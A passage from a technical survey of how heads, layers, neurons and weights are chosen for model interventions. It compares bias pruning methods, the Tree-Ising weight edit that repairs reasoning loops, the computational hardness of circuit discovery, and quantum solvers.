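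Dasu and colleagues designed Attention Pruning to account for those combinations. To train the small networks that predict bias and perplexity, they pruned random sets of heads, usually up to 10% or 20% of the total, and measured both. They collected 27,493 samples for Llama-2-7B and up to 56,897 for smaller models. For each bias measurement, they used a fraction of the available prompts and kept every social group in its usual proportion. They also capped the recorded perplexities because pruning some sets of heads made the model unusable. In GPT-Neo-125M, perplexity reached more than a trillion, and without a cap, the differences between useful sets would have been too small for the network to learn.

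For Llama-2-7B, each surrogate takes the 1,024 mask entries as input, passes them through layers of 256 and 128 neurons, and outputs one number. Evaluating a mask this way takes 0.34 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while running the language model on a graphics card takes about 13 minutes. This makes the search about 2.3 million times faster, so it can evaluate some 32 million masks within its three-hour limit. But collecting the samples and training the networks took about 1,900 GPU hours. Attention Pruning measured about 27 times as many masks as FASP, which needs to test each of the 1,024 heads only once.

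Dasu and colleagues ran both methods on the same six models. Each cell gives bias, then perplexity, and lower is better for both:

| Model | Unpruned | FASP | Attention Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428, 65.3 | 0.310, 78.2 | 0.288, 74.9 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402, 43.6 | 0.270, 58.1 | 0.255, 52.1 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.399, 35.6 | 0.221, 47.2 | 0.241, 41.9 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.435, 17.4 | 0.339, 19.4 | 0.285, 18.5 |
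| GPT-J-6B | 0.446, 11.70 | 0.288, 13.23 | 0.264, 13.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.400, 6.8 | 0.342, 6.8 | 0.316, 7.2 |

Attention Pruning left less bias than FASP and had lower perplexity in four of the six models. In GPT-Neo-125M it left more bias but had lower perplexity, and in Llama-2-7B it left less bias but had higher perplexity. Attention Pruning's largest reduction in bias, relative to the original model, was 40.8% in GPT-J-6B, compared with 35.4% for FASP. In GPT-2, the difference in bias between the two methods was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

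The best evidence for joint selection comes from GPT-Neo-1.3B, where Attention Pruning reduced bias considerably more than FASP while removing at most 5% of the heads, compared with FASP's 16%. Pruning for gender bias also lowered bias about race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in every model, so the search did not just overfit to the gender prompts.

The surrogates are less precise than they appear from their low average errors. For Llama-2-7B, the mean squared error of 0.0046 in predicted bias means a typical error of about 0.07, well above the method's lead of 0.026 over FASP. Part of this error is noise from measuring bias on a sample of prompts. But when Dasu and colleagues had the search minimise predicted bias alone, it chose a mask with an actual bias of 0.37, worse than the 0.317 from minimising bias and perplexity together. A search through millions of masks tends to pick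 masks whose scores the surrogate underestimates.

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) uses a similar small network to predict the effect of removing layers. The network is trained on masks that remove about the same share of layers as the masks it will be used to evaluate, which helps keep its predictions useful. If a safety intervention changes only a few heads, a network trained on samples with 10% or 20% of the heads removed could predict the effect poorly.

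### When joint selection is worth the effort

Joint selection can help most when the intervention changes a large share of the model. It can also be worthwhile for smaller selections if the components interact strongly. Neighbouring layers interact strongly when a developer removes them, and the results on pronouns in Llama-3.2-1B suggest that some heads do too. A developer can check for strong interactions with little compute by testing the top-ranked selection as a whole. If its effect is close to the sum of the components' separate effects, a search among similar components can improve little on the ranking, though it might still find backup components that the ranking missed.

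A joint search also needs an objective that stays accurate for the selections it considers. EvoPress scores selections by running the pruned model, which is practical for a few dozen layers. With a thousand heads, a developer may need a surrogate objective and should then test several of its top-scoring selections on the real model. The selection matters less if the model will be trained further, as the shrinking MMLU gap in Qwen3-14B illustrates.

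Many safety edits change only a few components. Compression studies found that ranking was competitive under similar conditions, but they removed layers and then measured general ability on benchmarks. Refusal may depend on interactions between components that those benchmarks do not detect.

Researchers have yet to compare ranking and joint search directly on one safety intervention with equal budgets and equal compute. The test of Attention Pruning against FASP comes closest, but the two methods removed different numbers of heads and used very different numbers of model runs. A direct comparison could use the edit in *From Detection to Refusal* that strengthens attention heads. Each method would choose the same number of heads and get the same number of model runs, including any used to train a surrogate. Ranking could use its spare runs to test more prompts per head or compare several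 scores. The researchers would then test both edited models on new attacks, harmless requests that look harmful, and ordinary tasks.

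## Does the gain come from the solver or from the objective?

Most comparisons of joint selection with ranking changed both the score and the search method, so they can't show which produced a gain. Tree-Ising comes closer to separating them, because Salloum and Ali solved one surrogate objective in several ways and also changed the objective while keeping the solver. They edited weights to repair reasoning loops, but tested no safety behaviour.

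### The loops and an agent's repair

Qwen3.5-0.8B has 873 million weights. In thinking mode, it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often repeats the same passage until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, 93% of its answers reach the limit of 32,768 tokens, and 7.9% are correct.

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make this model better at mathematics by editing its weights. The agent could analyse the weights in Python and request 50 batches of forward passes, but it had no gradients. It traced the loops to a direction u in the residual stream, which the feed-forward blocks of layers 15 and 19 write to. In each layer it then changed the output weights of 64 neurons:

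W′ = W − 6uuᵀW.

Since u has length 1, the edit multiplies the part of each neuron's output along u by 1 − 6 = −5 and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy rose to 48.1%. Maier (2026) cautions in *Weight-Space Programming* that the researchers made only one run for each budget of forward passes, and that the run with 25 passes reached only 14.1%.

### How Tree-Ising builds an edit

Tree-Ising replaces the agent's judgement with a fixed procedure:

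1. **Collect statistics.** The unedited model answers 384 practice problems. From 224 looping answers and 33 correct ones, the method computes a loop direction (average activations during loops minus those during productive text) and a concluding direction (the last 64 tokens of thinking minus the earlier ones). The target direction u is the loop direction minus half the concluding direction, rescaled to length 1.
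2. **Choose the layers.** Each feed-forward block's score is how much more it writes along u during loops than during productive text. The method takes the two highest-scoring layers but excludes the final one.
3. **Restrict the changes.** The model stores each weight as a sign, an exponent and a short fraction. An edit may multiply a weight by −1, ±2, ±4, ±½ or ¼, which alters only the sign and the exponent and so needs no rounding. It may not alter the largest exponent in any group of 64 weights.
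4. **Prepare the 0/1 choices.** In each layer the method keeps the 512 neurons that write most along u during loops. For each of their weights it picks the factor that works best on its own. The remaining question is whether to apply it.
5. **Solve.** Simulated annealing looks for the best mask.

The scan in step 2 selects layers 15 and 19, the same layers the agent selected. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because Salloum and Ali decided to exclude the final layer after seeing the scores. A gradient-based score would have ranked layers 14, 21, 18 and 16 highest.

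Let Δ be the matrix of changes to one layer's output weights, a the activations of its neurons, and μ the average of a during loops. The objective is to minimise

γ · uᵀΔμ + (average of ‖Δa‖² over productive text) + λ · (number of changed weights).

The first term, which Salloum and Ali call the dose, is how far the edit moves the layer's output along u during loops. It should be negative. The second term measures how much the edit disturbs the output on text the model should keep producing, and the third adds λ for every changed weight.

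Each row of Δ affects only one entry of the layer's output, so the dose, the squared length and the number of changed weights are all sums over rows. No term multiplies weights from different rows, so the problem splits exactly into one QUBO per row, which gives 2,048 QUBOs of 512 variables each across the two layers. Only the constants connect the rows. The method adjusts γ until the whole edit reaches a chosen dose, and doubles λ if more than 65,536 weights in a layer change.

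### A row with two weights

For a row with two candidate weights, let δᵢ be the change that the preselected factor would make to weight i. Let v be the row's entry of u, and Cᵢⱼ the average of aᵢaⱼ over productive text. The row's objective is

(γvμ₁δ₁ + C₁₁δ₁² + λ)x₁ + (γvμ₂δ₂ + C₂₂δ₂² + λ)x₂ + 2C₁₂δ₁δ₂x₁x₂.

Suppose γ, v, μ₁ and μ₂ are all 1, both weights are 0.5, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 0.5, C₁₂ = 0.4 and λ = 0.1. The best factor for either weight alone is −1, which turns 0.5 into −0.5, so δ₁ = δ₂ = −1.

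| Signs flipped | Dose term | Disturbance | Charge for changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One (either) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Both | −2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Flipping either neuron's sign alone helps, but the two neurons tend to be active together on productive text. Flipping both therefore disturbs the output more than the two separate disturbances combined, which cancels the benefit, so the best mask flips only one sign.

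If the weights can change by any amount and there is no penalty on the number of changed weights, the best edit lowers both weights by 0.56. The first two terms then add up to −0.56, slightly better than the −0.5 from one flip. With the penalty of 0.1 per changed weight, that edit totals −0.36 and the single flip totals −0.4, so the discrete edit is better only because the objective counts how many weights change.

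### Results on two models

Salloum and Ali tested both edits with the same software and settings. The figures for the unedited model come from Takehi and colleagues.

| | Unedited | Agent's edit | Tree-Ising |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 7.9% | 51.7% | 54.6% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 13.8% | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Weights changed | – | 130,188 | 112,630 |
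| Forward-pass requests | – | 50 | 4 |
| Time to produce the edit | – | 15.6 hours | 31 minutes |
| Cost | – | $312 | $0.90 |

Tree-Ising's leads on MATH-500 and GSM8K remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. It also led on three other mathematics benchmarks, but chance could explain those leads. On the 400 MATH-500 problems not used in development, Tree-Ising scored 53.8% and the agent's edit scored 50.8%.

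The costs are not directly comparable because the agent had to discover the fault, whereas Salloum and Ali designed their recipe after studying the agent's logs. They reused the agent's two layers and set the dose to 1.6 times the agent's. The different dose also complicates the accuracy comparison, since they never tested an edit at the agent's dose.

Qwen3.5-2B is a better test of the recipe because there was no earlier repair of this model to copy. The scan again selected layers 15 and 19, and the dose depended only on the unedited model. GSM8K accuracy rose from 21.6% to 69.4%. The edited model solved 669 problems that the original had failed, and failed 38 of the 285 that the original had solved. Salloum and Ali had the model always choose the most likely next token because it looped most under that setting, so the gain may be smaller under normal sampling. Both models use full attention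 in only six of their 24 layers, including 15 and 19, and the scan may have selected the same layers twice because of this shared architecture.

### Changing the solver and changing the objective

The most informative experiment used 128 practice problems held out from the construction of the edit. Salloum and Ali varied one choice at a time. They also solved the objective with no restriction on the size or number of changes. In that case it is an ordinary quadratic function, and setting its derivative to zero gives

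Δ = −(γ/2) · u(C⁻¹μ)ᵀ,

where C is the matrix of the averages Cᵢⱼ. A computer only has to solve a system of linear equations (after adding a small constant to the diagonal of C for stability), so no search takes place.

| Edit | Accuracy | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 57.0% | 112,630 |
| Simulated bifurcation | 56.3% | about 108,300 |
| Greedy solver | 53.9% | about 112,000 |
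| Continuous edit from the formula | 57.8% | 7.0 million |
| Annealing, without the concluding direction | 43.8% | about 112,300 |
| Annealing, only factors −1, 2 and ½ | 50.0% | about 122,700 |
| Continuous removal of u, ignoring productive text | 38.3% | 6.9 million |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the first four rows are indistinguishable. The model solved 73 problems with annealing, 69 with the greedy solver and 74 with the continuous edit.

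Changing the objective had much larger effects. Without the concluding direction, the edited model solved 17 fewer problems, and the share of its answers that hit the token limit rose from 23% to 53%. Many answers no longer looped but still failed to finish. With two continuous edits of the same dose, the model solved 25 fewer problems when the edit did not protect productive text than when it did.

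In this experiment, discrete search made the edit smaller but did not measurably improve accuracy. The continuous edit changed 96% of the weights in the two matrices, 62 times as many as Tree-Ising. The discrete edit is smaller because of the penalty on changed weights and the limited set of candidates. It doesn't require a strong solver, since the greedy one changed about as many weights as annealing did. Salloum and Ali did not test a continuous edit with a cap on the number of changes, like the cap DSI enforces when it steers neurons, so it is unclear whether 0/1 variables are necessary.

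Better solutions to the row problems may not improve the repaired model, because the surrogate is only approximate. It uses statistics from the unedited model and ignores how an edit to layer 15 changes the inputs to layer 19. Small differences in its value therefore predict little about the repaired model. Similarly, the pair of layers that another surrogate ranked eighth produced a far better model than the pair it ranked first.

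Faster hardware would not help much either, because the solver takes only 8.8 of the recipe's 30.6 minutes. Even an instant solver would make the recipe at most 1.4 times as fast. Salloum and Ali ran eight variables from one row on an IBM quantum processor, which returned the best mask in 110 of 1,024 samples, but they did not write the result into a model. An ordinary computer can check all 256 possible masks almost instantly.

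### Smaller edits found without a discrete solver

The size of an edit depends on how a developer stores it. The continuous edit changes 7.0 million numbers when it is written into the weights. If it is stored separately and applied while the model runs, it needs only two vectors (4,608 numbers) per layer. Tree-Ising's patch needs about 56,000 positions and factors per layer.

Four other studies from November 2026 examined repairs of the same model. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used a gradient ranking. The method sums the absolute gradient of each weight over the model's own correct answers, selects the k weights with the largest sums and trains only those. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and two samples per problem, MATH-500 accuracy was as follows:

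| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 140 | 39.0% | not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

The choice of positions decided whether the repair worked with 1,398 weights, but random positions did nearly as well with 139,750, which is slightly more than the agent or Tree-Ising changed. Tree-Ising sets its values without training, so this result does not prove that its choice of positions is unimportant. It does mean that Tree-Ising needs a random-position control, which Salloum and Ali did not run.

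In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the agent's task to another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Claude's best edit changed 6,144 weights near the output. It scaled down all the output scores, which makes sampling more random, and adjusted the scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the thinking. The scaling alone raised accuracy from 6.7% to 20.9%, and the whole edit raised it to 58.1%.

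Most of the gain is possible without changing any weights. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) recovered 93% of the improvement from the agent's edit by switching thinking mode off. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that the edited model solved, under some change of decoding settings, so the edit mostly let the model finish work it could already do.

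With the 32,768-token limit, the results on MATH-500 were:

| Change to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off (Yang and colleagues) | 0 | 48.6% |
| Gradient-chosen weights (Syed) | about 1,400 | 45.7% |
| Claude's output edit (Kundu) | 6,144 | 58.1% |
| Tree-Ising (Salloum and Ali) | 112,630 | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra's edit (Salloum and Ali) | 130,188 | 51.7% |

The studies used separate test runs, so gaps of a few points between them mean little. But the agent's edit scored 51.7% for Yang and colleagues and 52.1% for Syed, which suggests that the two studies' measurements are comparable. Kundu's edit changed about a twentieth as many weights as Tree-Ising's and was at least as accurate. Tree-Ising could not have found Kundu's edit, because its solver looks for the smallest edit only within the two feed-forward matrices it is allowed to change.

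The number of weights changed was also a poor guide to the gain within a single matrix. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra edited the output weights of the same model's last feed-forward block in three separate runs. Changing 1,023 weights raised MATH-500 accuracy by 29.5 points, changing 1.04 million raised it by 5.0, and changing 1.98 million raised it by 27.3.

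### When a small edit matters for safety

A developer might want a small edit so that auditors can work out what it does. These repairs suggest that an edit's structure helps with this more than a low number of changes. Syed could describe the agent's 130,000 changes in one line because they all act along a single direction in each layer. Another of Syed's edits, which trained 4,096 weights in the first three layers, behaved like a constant vector added to each layer's output. Adding those three vectors to the unedited model gave 45.8% on 96 problems, against 42.7% for the edited weights. Tree-Ising chooses its positions separately in every row, so its edit probably has no description that short. None of these studies tested whether auditors understand sparse edits better than dense ones.

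Tree-Ising has an advantage when a developer wants to undo an edit. Multiplying by a power of two loses no digits, so anyone with the list of positions and factors can restore the original weights exactly. Reversing a continuous edit can leave rounding errors unless the developer has kept the original values. Developers will usually have kept them, in which case the advantage is a smaller file.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that outsiders who have only the edited weights can often identify an edited fact and restore the model's original answer. This works because such edits are concentrated in a matrix's strongest singular directions, the few patterns that account for most of its effect. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) uses the same concentration to target individual edits. Scattered sign flips may not be concentrated in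 this way, in which case a sparse edit would be harder for outsiders to detect and remove than a dense one with a simple structure.

The evidence is mostly against the most important claim for small edits, that they cause fewer side effects. It comes largely from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared possible predictors of forgetting and found that the best was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, which measures how much their predictions differ. Measures of how far the weights had moved did worse. Some updates in that study looked sparse only because the number format rounded small changes away, and a more precise format removed the sparsity without changing performance. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52, so KL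 divergence does not fully predict forgetting either.

Which weights change can matter more than how many change. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) discarded 85% of the weight changes from fine-tuning. Keeping the largest 15% caused severe forgetting, while choosing the 15% with a criterion designed to limit forgetting caused substantially less. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), sparse updates to memory layers did little harm when those layers were added to the model, but perplexity rose by about 26% when they replaced existing feed-forward blocks.

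Small edits can also have broad effects. The mathematics edit that Hu and colleagues used as their main example raised accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark by 12 points, although it did not target that ability. A harmful side effect could spread in the same way. Salloum and Ali measured no abilities outside mathematics. Their disturbance term protects utility more directly than their limit on changed weights does, but it covers only text from the practice problems.

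### A test that could separate the solvers

A fair comparison would give every solver the same rows, candidate weights, factors and values of γ and λ. Salloum and Ali recommend such matched instances for future work on quantum hardware, but they would suit ordinary solvers equally well. An exact solver would find the true optimum, so researchers could see how far the greedy solver and annealing fall short of it and whether closing the gap improves the model. Rows of 512 variables may be too large to solve exactly. With 20 candidates per row, a computer could check all roughly one million masks, though masks limited to so few neurons might not stop the loops.

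The discrete edit should be compared with two continuous edits, the unrestricted one from the formula and one that can change only as many weights as the discrete edit does. The second comparison would show whether discrete factors add anything beyond sparsity. An edit to the same number of randomly chosen weights would show whether it matters which weights are selected. All of the edits should reach the same measured dose.

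The shortage of test problems is easy to fix. When Salloum and Ali compared annealing with simulated bifurcation on the full MATH-500, with four answers per problem, the difference had a standard error of 0.9 points. At that precision, a true gap of three points, like the one between annealing and the greedy solver on the practice problems, would be statistically significant over 90% of the time. Detecting a one-point gap 80% of the time would take about 3,200 problems. Annealing is random, so each solver also needs several runs.

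To get a safety result, researchers would have to replace the loop direction with one related to refusal or harmful compliance, and protect the model's outputs on a wide range of ordinary requests. They would then test every edit, including the continuous ones, for responses to new attacks, refusals of harmless requests and general ability.

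## How large a selection problem can be solved?

An ordinary computer can check every mask for a row of 20 candidate weights, but the count grows very quickly with the number of components. The number of ways to choose k components out of N is

C(N, k) = N! / (k! × (N − k)!),

where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. The table compares a budget of eight components with a budget of one-tenth of them.

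| Components | Ways to choose 8 | Ways to choose a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 80 layers | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,024 heads | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | about 10¹⁴³ |
| 1 million neurons | 2.5 × 10⁴³ | a number with about 141,000 digits |

In the first entry, Jansen and colleagues used a quadratic surrogate to check 29 billion masks in two days. There are a billion times as many sets of eight heads, so checking them all at that speed would take about 5.5 million years.

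Sorting the components is enough to solve even a large selection problem when their effects add up. If the components interact, a solver must exploit some other structure or return a mask that it can't prove optimal.

### Hardness results for finding circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied which of these problems an algorithm can always solve efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Their theorems cover multilayer perceptrons, networks built only from feed-forward layers, with each neuron as a component. Two of their problems resemble the choices in a safety intervention:

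- **Ablation:** find a set of neurons within the budget whose removal changes the network's output.
- **Sufficient circuit:** find a set of neurons within the budget that reproduces the output on its own.

Both problems are NP-complete for a single known input. A developer can quickly check whether a proposed set works by running the network, but no algorithm can efficiently find such a set in every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Adding a limit on lost utility doesn't make the worst case easier, because the limit may be too loose to rule anything out. But a developer can efficiently translate either problem into a SAT problem and use an existing solver, which may work well in practice.

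A sufficient circuit is even harder to find if it must match the model on every possible input, because checking one proposed circuit then requires searching for an input on which it fails. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version of the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class thought to be harder than NP, so it probably cannot be translated efficiently into SAT.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't generally help. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, or get as close to its size in percentage terms as the developer wants. The theorems also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally give a wrong answer or run for too long. These results alone don't rule out an efficient algorithm that always finds a circuit within, say, twice the smallest size.

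A small budget doesn't remove the difficulty either. The time to check every set of k neurons out of N grows roughly as Nᵏ. An algorithm that confined the explosive growth to k might take 2ᵏ × N² steps. For eight out of 1,024 neurons, that would be about 270 million steps instead of 2.9 × 10¹⁹ checks. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the ablation problem is W[1]-hard, which is strong evidence that no algorithm of this kind exists. The result holds even if the network also has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights.

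Some weaker questions are much easier. A quasi-minimal circuit only has to contain one component that it can't do without. To find one, a developer can list the components in any order and remove them from the top. The full model is faithful and the empty one isn't, so at some point removing one more component breaks the circuit. Binary search finds such a point by repeatedly halving the list. Hadad and colleagues compare this with a single pass through the components, and with repeated passes until every remaining component is necessary. With 1,024 heads, binary search needs about 10 tests, a single pass needs 1,024, and repeated passes need up to about 525,000. Binary search is of little use for safety, because removing the component it identifies breaks the small circuit, but the full model may have a backup for that component.

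A developer can also test for backups within a small set of components. Adolfi and colleagues show that the computation needed to decide whether a behaviour survives every removal of up to k components from a chosen set grows explosively only with the size of that set. Ten heads that may be backups have 1,024 subsets, so testing them all is practical.

### What the theorems mean for trained models

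These are worst-case results. Their proofs construct networks that encode problems already known to be hard, and training may never produce such networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes the problem easier, but they think the evidence suggests otherwise, because existing methods often find unfaithful circuits or disagree with each other. That evidence is ambiguous, since inaccurate component scores could cause the same failures.

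The theorems apply to choosing neurons in transformers, because transformers contain feed-forward layers, but they don't directly cover choosing whole layers or heads. They describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so a computer may still be able to solve a problem with 80 variables. A developer usually needs only a selection that works well enough, which may be much easier to find than the smallest one.

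The theorems do make it very unlikely that any fast method can guarantee the smallest selection in every network. A developer who needs a guarantee has to restrict the problem or use known structure. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives an example from a related problem, deciding which inputs a system can do without. Proving that even one input is unnecessary is generally intractable when a compact circuit describes the system. But one digit classifier, which reads 16 image blocks with four possible values each, was built from decision trees. Comparing the regions defined by the trees' leaves showed which blocks were needed across all 4.3 billion possible images, without checking each one. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 were needed for all possible images. Researchers have no comparably simple description of a transformer.

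### Searching for a selection and evaluating it

Solving a selection problem takes time both to search over masks and to run the changed model to evaluate each one. For heads, evaluation usually takes most of that time. The bias test that Dasu and colleagues used takes about 13 minutes per mask on Llama-2-7B. At that rate, testing each of the 1,024 heads once would take nine days on one graphics card. Greedily choosing 31 heads would require 31,279 tests and take 282 days, although deciding which head to add after each round takes almost no time. Searching with a learned surrogate is fast, but most of the time is then spent on the model runs that produce its training data.

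For layers, the size of problem that can be solved depends on whether the developer wants proof that a selection is optimal. An exhaustive search provides that proof but can take days. Tabu search takes seconds, so testing and retraining the pruned models take most of the time. Jansen and colleagues' retraining took about a day on four H200 graphics cards. However, tabu search missed some of the next-best masks in the harder cases, and those can matter because the surrogate's top choice is often not the best in practice.

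For weights, the balance between solving time and model-running time depends on how the developer divides the problem. Salloum and Ali's annealing took less than a third of the total time. Running the model took the rest: 5.7 minutes to generate answers, 5.1 to collect statistics and 11.0 to test the finished edit. If they had not divided the problem into rows, the surrogate could have become the main obstacle, because a general quadratic formula for a million weights has coefficients for 500 billion pairs, which would fill about two terabytes at four bytes each.

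### Ways to shrink the problem

The simplest way to make the selection problem smaller is to choose larger components. Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 heads but only 80 layers, so a developer can check every possible set of layers if the intervention may change only a few. But the intervention must then change everything in each selected layer, including parts that ordinary tasks need.

Another way is to discard most candidates before the search. Salloum and Ali keep 512 of the 3,584 neurons in each layer and fix one possible change for each of their weights, which leaves about 10¹⁵⁴ possible edits to one row. If the solver could choose among all eight factors, each weight would have nine options, including no change, and the row would have about 10⁴⁸⁹ possible edits. But Salloum and Ali score the neurons individually, so the solver can't select one that matters only in combination with others.

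Splitting the problem into independent parts reduces the search even more. Tree-Ising's roughly one million candidate weights would have 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible masks if treated as a single problem. Tree-Ising instead splits them by row into 2,048 problems with 2⁵¹² masks each. The drawback is that its surrogate ignores how an edit to one layer affects the next.

A learned surrogate makes each mask faster to score instead of reducing the number of masks, and it gives up some accuracy.

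A coarse-to-fine search first chooses layers and then looks for heads or neurons inside them. It can wrongly reject a layer that contains only a few important neurons. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by training soft masks for blocks, heads and neurons at the same time. The masks work much like Yan and colleagues', but training rewards circuits that match the full model and give the right answer. If a block's mask is off after rounding, everything inside the block is off too.

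GPT-2 small needs 55,465 mask entries, nearly all of them for neurons. Training took just under six minutes and used 6.3 gigabytes of memory. A method that trains masks for connections took 46 minutes and used 33 gigabytes. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the first method removed half of the feed-forward blocks and gave the right answer 95.8% of the time. The connection-based method kept every feed-forward block and scored 95.2%. But the smaller circuit was less faithful to the full model, with a KL divergence of 0.47 instead of 0.17.

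Haider and colleagues also ran their method on Llama-3.1-8B using one 40-gigabyte graphics card. By the same count, that model would need roughly 720,000 mask entries. They tested names, pronouns and numbers, but no safety behaviour. They warn that removing components this way could disable refusal.

### The largest problems so far

For each main method, the table gives the largest problem for which the studies discussed so far report a running time or number of tests. "Variables" means the number of components the solver could choose from.

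| Study | Components | Variables | Solver | Time | Proved optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Layers | 80, choosing 8 | Exhaustive search | 2 days | Yes, for the surrogate |
| Jansen and colleagues | Layers | 80, choosing up to 40 | Tabu search | Seconds | No |
| Sieberling and colleagues | Attention and feed-forward blocks | 64 | Evolutionary search | 1 hour | No |
| Yan and colleagues | Heads | 384 | Greedy, running the model | 17 hours | No |
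| Dasu and colleagues | Heads | 1,024 | Simulated annealing | 3 hours, plus preparation | No |
| Hadad and colleagues | Neurons in a digit classifier | Just over 30 | MaxSAT and a verifier | Thousands of verifier calls per image | For some images |
| Haider and colleagues | Blocks, heads and neurons | 55,465 | Gradient descent on soft masks | 6 minutes | No |
| Salloum and Ali | Weights | 2,048 problems of 512 | Simulated annealing | 9 minutes | No |
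| Benbaki and colleagues | Weights in an image network | 4.2 million | Gradient steps with a hard limit | Under 1 minute | No |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Weights | 12 million, 4,096 at a time | Simulated annealing | 7.9 days | No |

The largest problem with a proven optimal solution had 80 variables, and the proof was possible only because the budget was eight. The methods that handle thousands or millions of variables follow gradients, use a surrogate or divide the problem, and none proves its mask optimal. The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Benbaki and colleagues handled 4.2 million weights in under a minute, while greedy selection among 384 heads took 17 hours because it ran the model for every candidate.

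### Quantum and quantum-inspired solvers

A quantum annealer can accept a QUBO directly only if it fits on the machine. Salloum and Ali's rows don't fit on D-Wave's Advantage2 annealer, because each has 512 variables and 130,816 pairwise terms, and the annealer has only 41,205 connections between its qubits. Even if every connection could represent a different pair, the machine could hold at most 287 variables that all interact. The real limit is lower because several qubits are usually needed to represent one variable.

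An eight-variable test on an IBM processor used a quantum algorithm called QAOA. It alternates two kinds of operation, and more rounds should make the best mask more likely to appear. In a noiseless simulation, the chance of getting the best mask rose from 2% with one round to 20% with two and 37% with three. On the processor, it rose from 3% to 11% with the second round, then fell to 5% with the third because errors outweighed the benefit of the extra round. Random guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time. The researchers tuned the algorithm by simulating it exactly on an ordinary computer, which required the value of all 256 masks, so they already knew the best mask before the quantum run began.

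In *Layer-wise QUBO-Based Training of CNN Classifiers for Quantum Annealing*, Atallah and Herrman (2026) train the last layer of a small image classifier by solving QUBOs with up to 380 variables. Their method is intended for quantum hardware, but all their experiments used simulated annealing on ordinary computers. They estimate that a version with 285 variables would fit on a D-Wave machine. A standard pretrained image network produces 512 features, which would require 5,130 variables per problem even at a moderate precision of 10 bits, more than the machine's roughly 5,000 qubits. They set the values of weights rather than choosing components, but the size limits are the same for both tasks.

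Quantum-inspired solvers have handled larger problems because they run on ordinary graphics cards. Salloum and Ali used one of them, simulated bifurcation, on all 2,048 of their rows, but they did not time it against simulated annealing under matched conditions, so it isn't clear which is faster.

Salloum and Ali conclude that their current row problems are not hard for classical solvers. They suggest that a quantum solver could have an advantage only on a harder formulation, such as choosing the factor for each weight together with the mask. They have not tested whether solving that larger problem would repair the model better.

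## Do carefully chosen components make the intervention last?

Most component scores measure where a behaviour arises, on the assumption that this is also the best place to change it. Zhang and colleagues build their survey's framework on the sequence of locating, steering and improving. If the best place to change a behaviour is elsewhere, a better solver will still choose the wrong components.

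### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", so that the model can no longer complete a fact about it. The technique then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. If a lot returns, those layers presumably carry the fact.

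The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, then overwrote each fact at several layers with ROME, which edits one feed-forward matrix. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger trace (correlation −0.13).

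This is an old model, and ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Tracing results were related to success on a different task, in which the edit had to make the model recall a fact despite the noise. Even on that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated both steps on models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Averaged over many facts, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle feed-forward layers, and edits also worked best around those layers. The two ranges overlapped but didn't match exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by measuring how well edits worked. Tracing can therefore find a promising range of layers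 even if it can't identify which one to edit for a particular fact.

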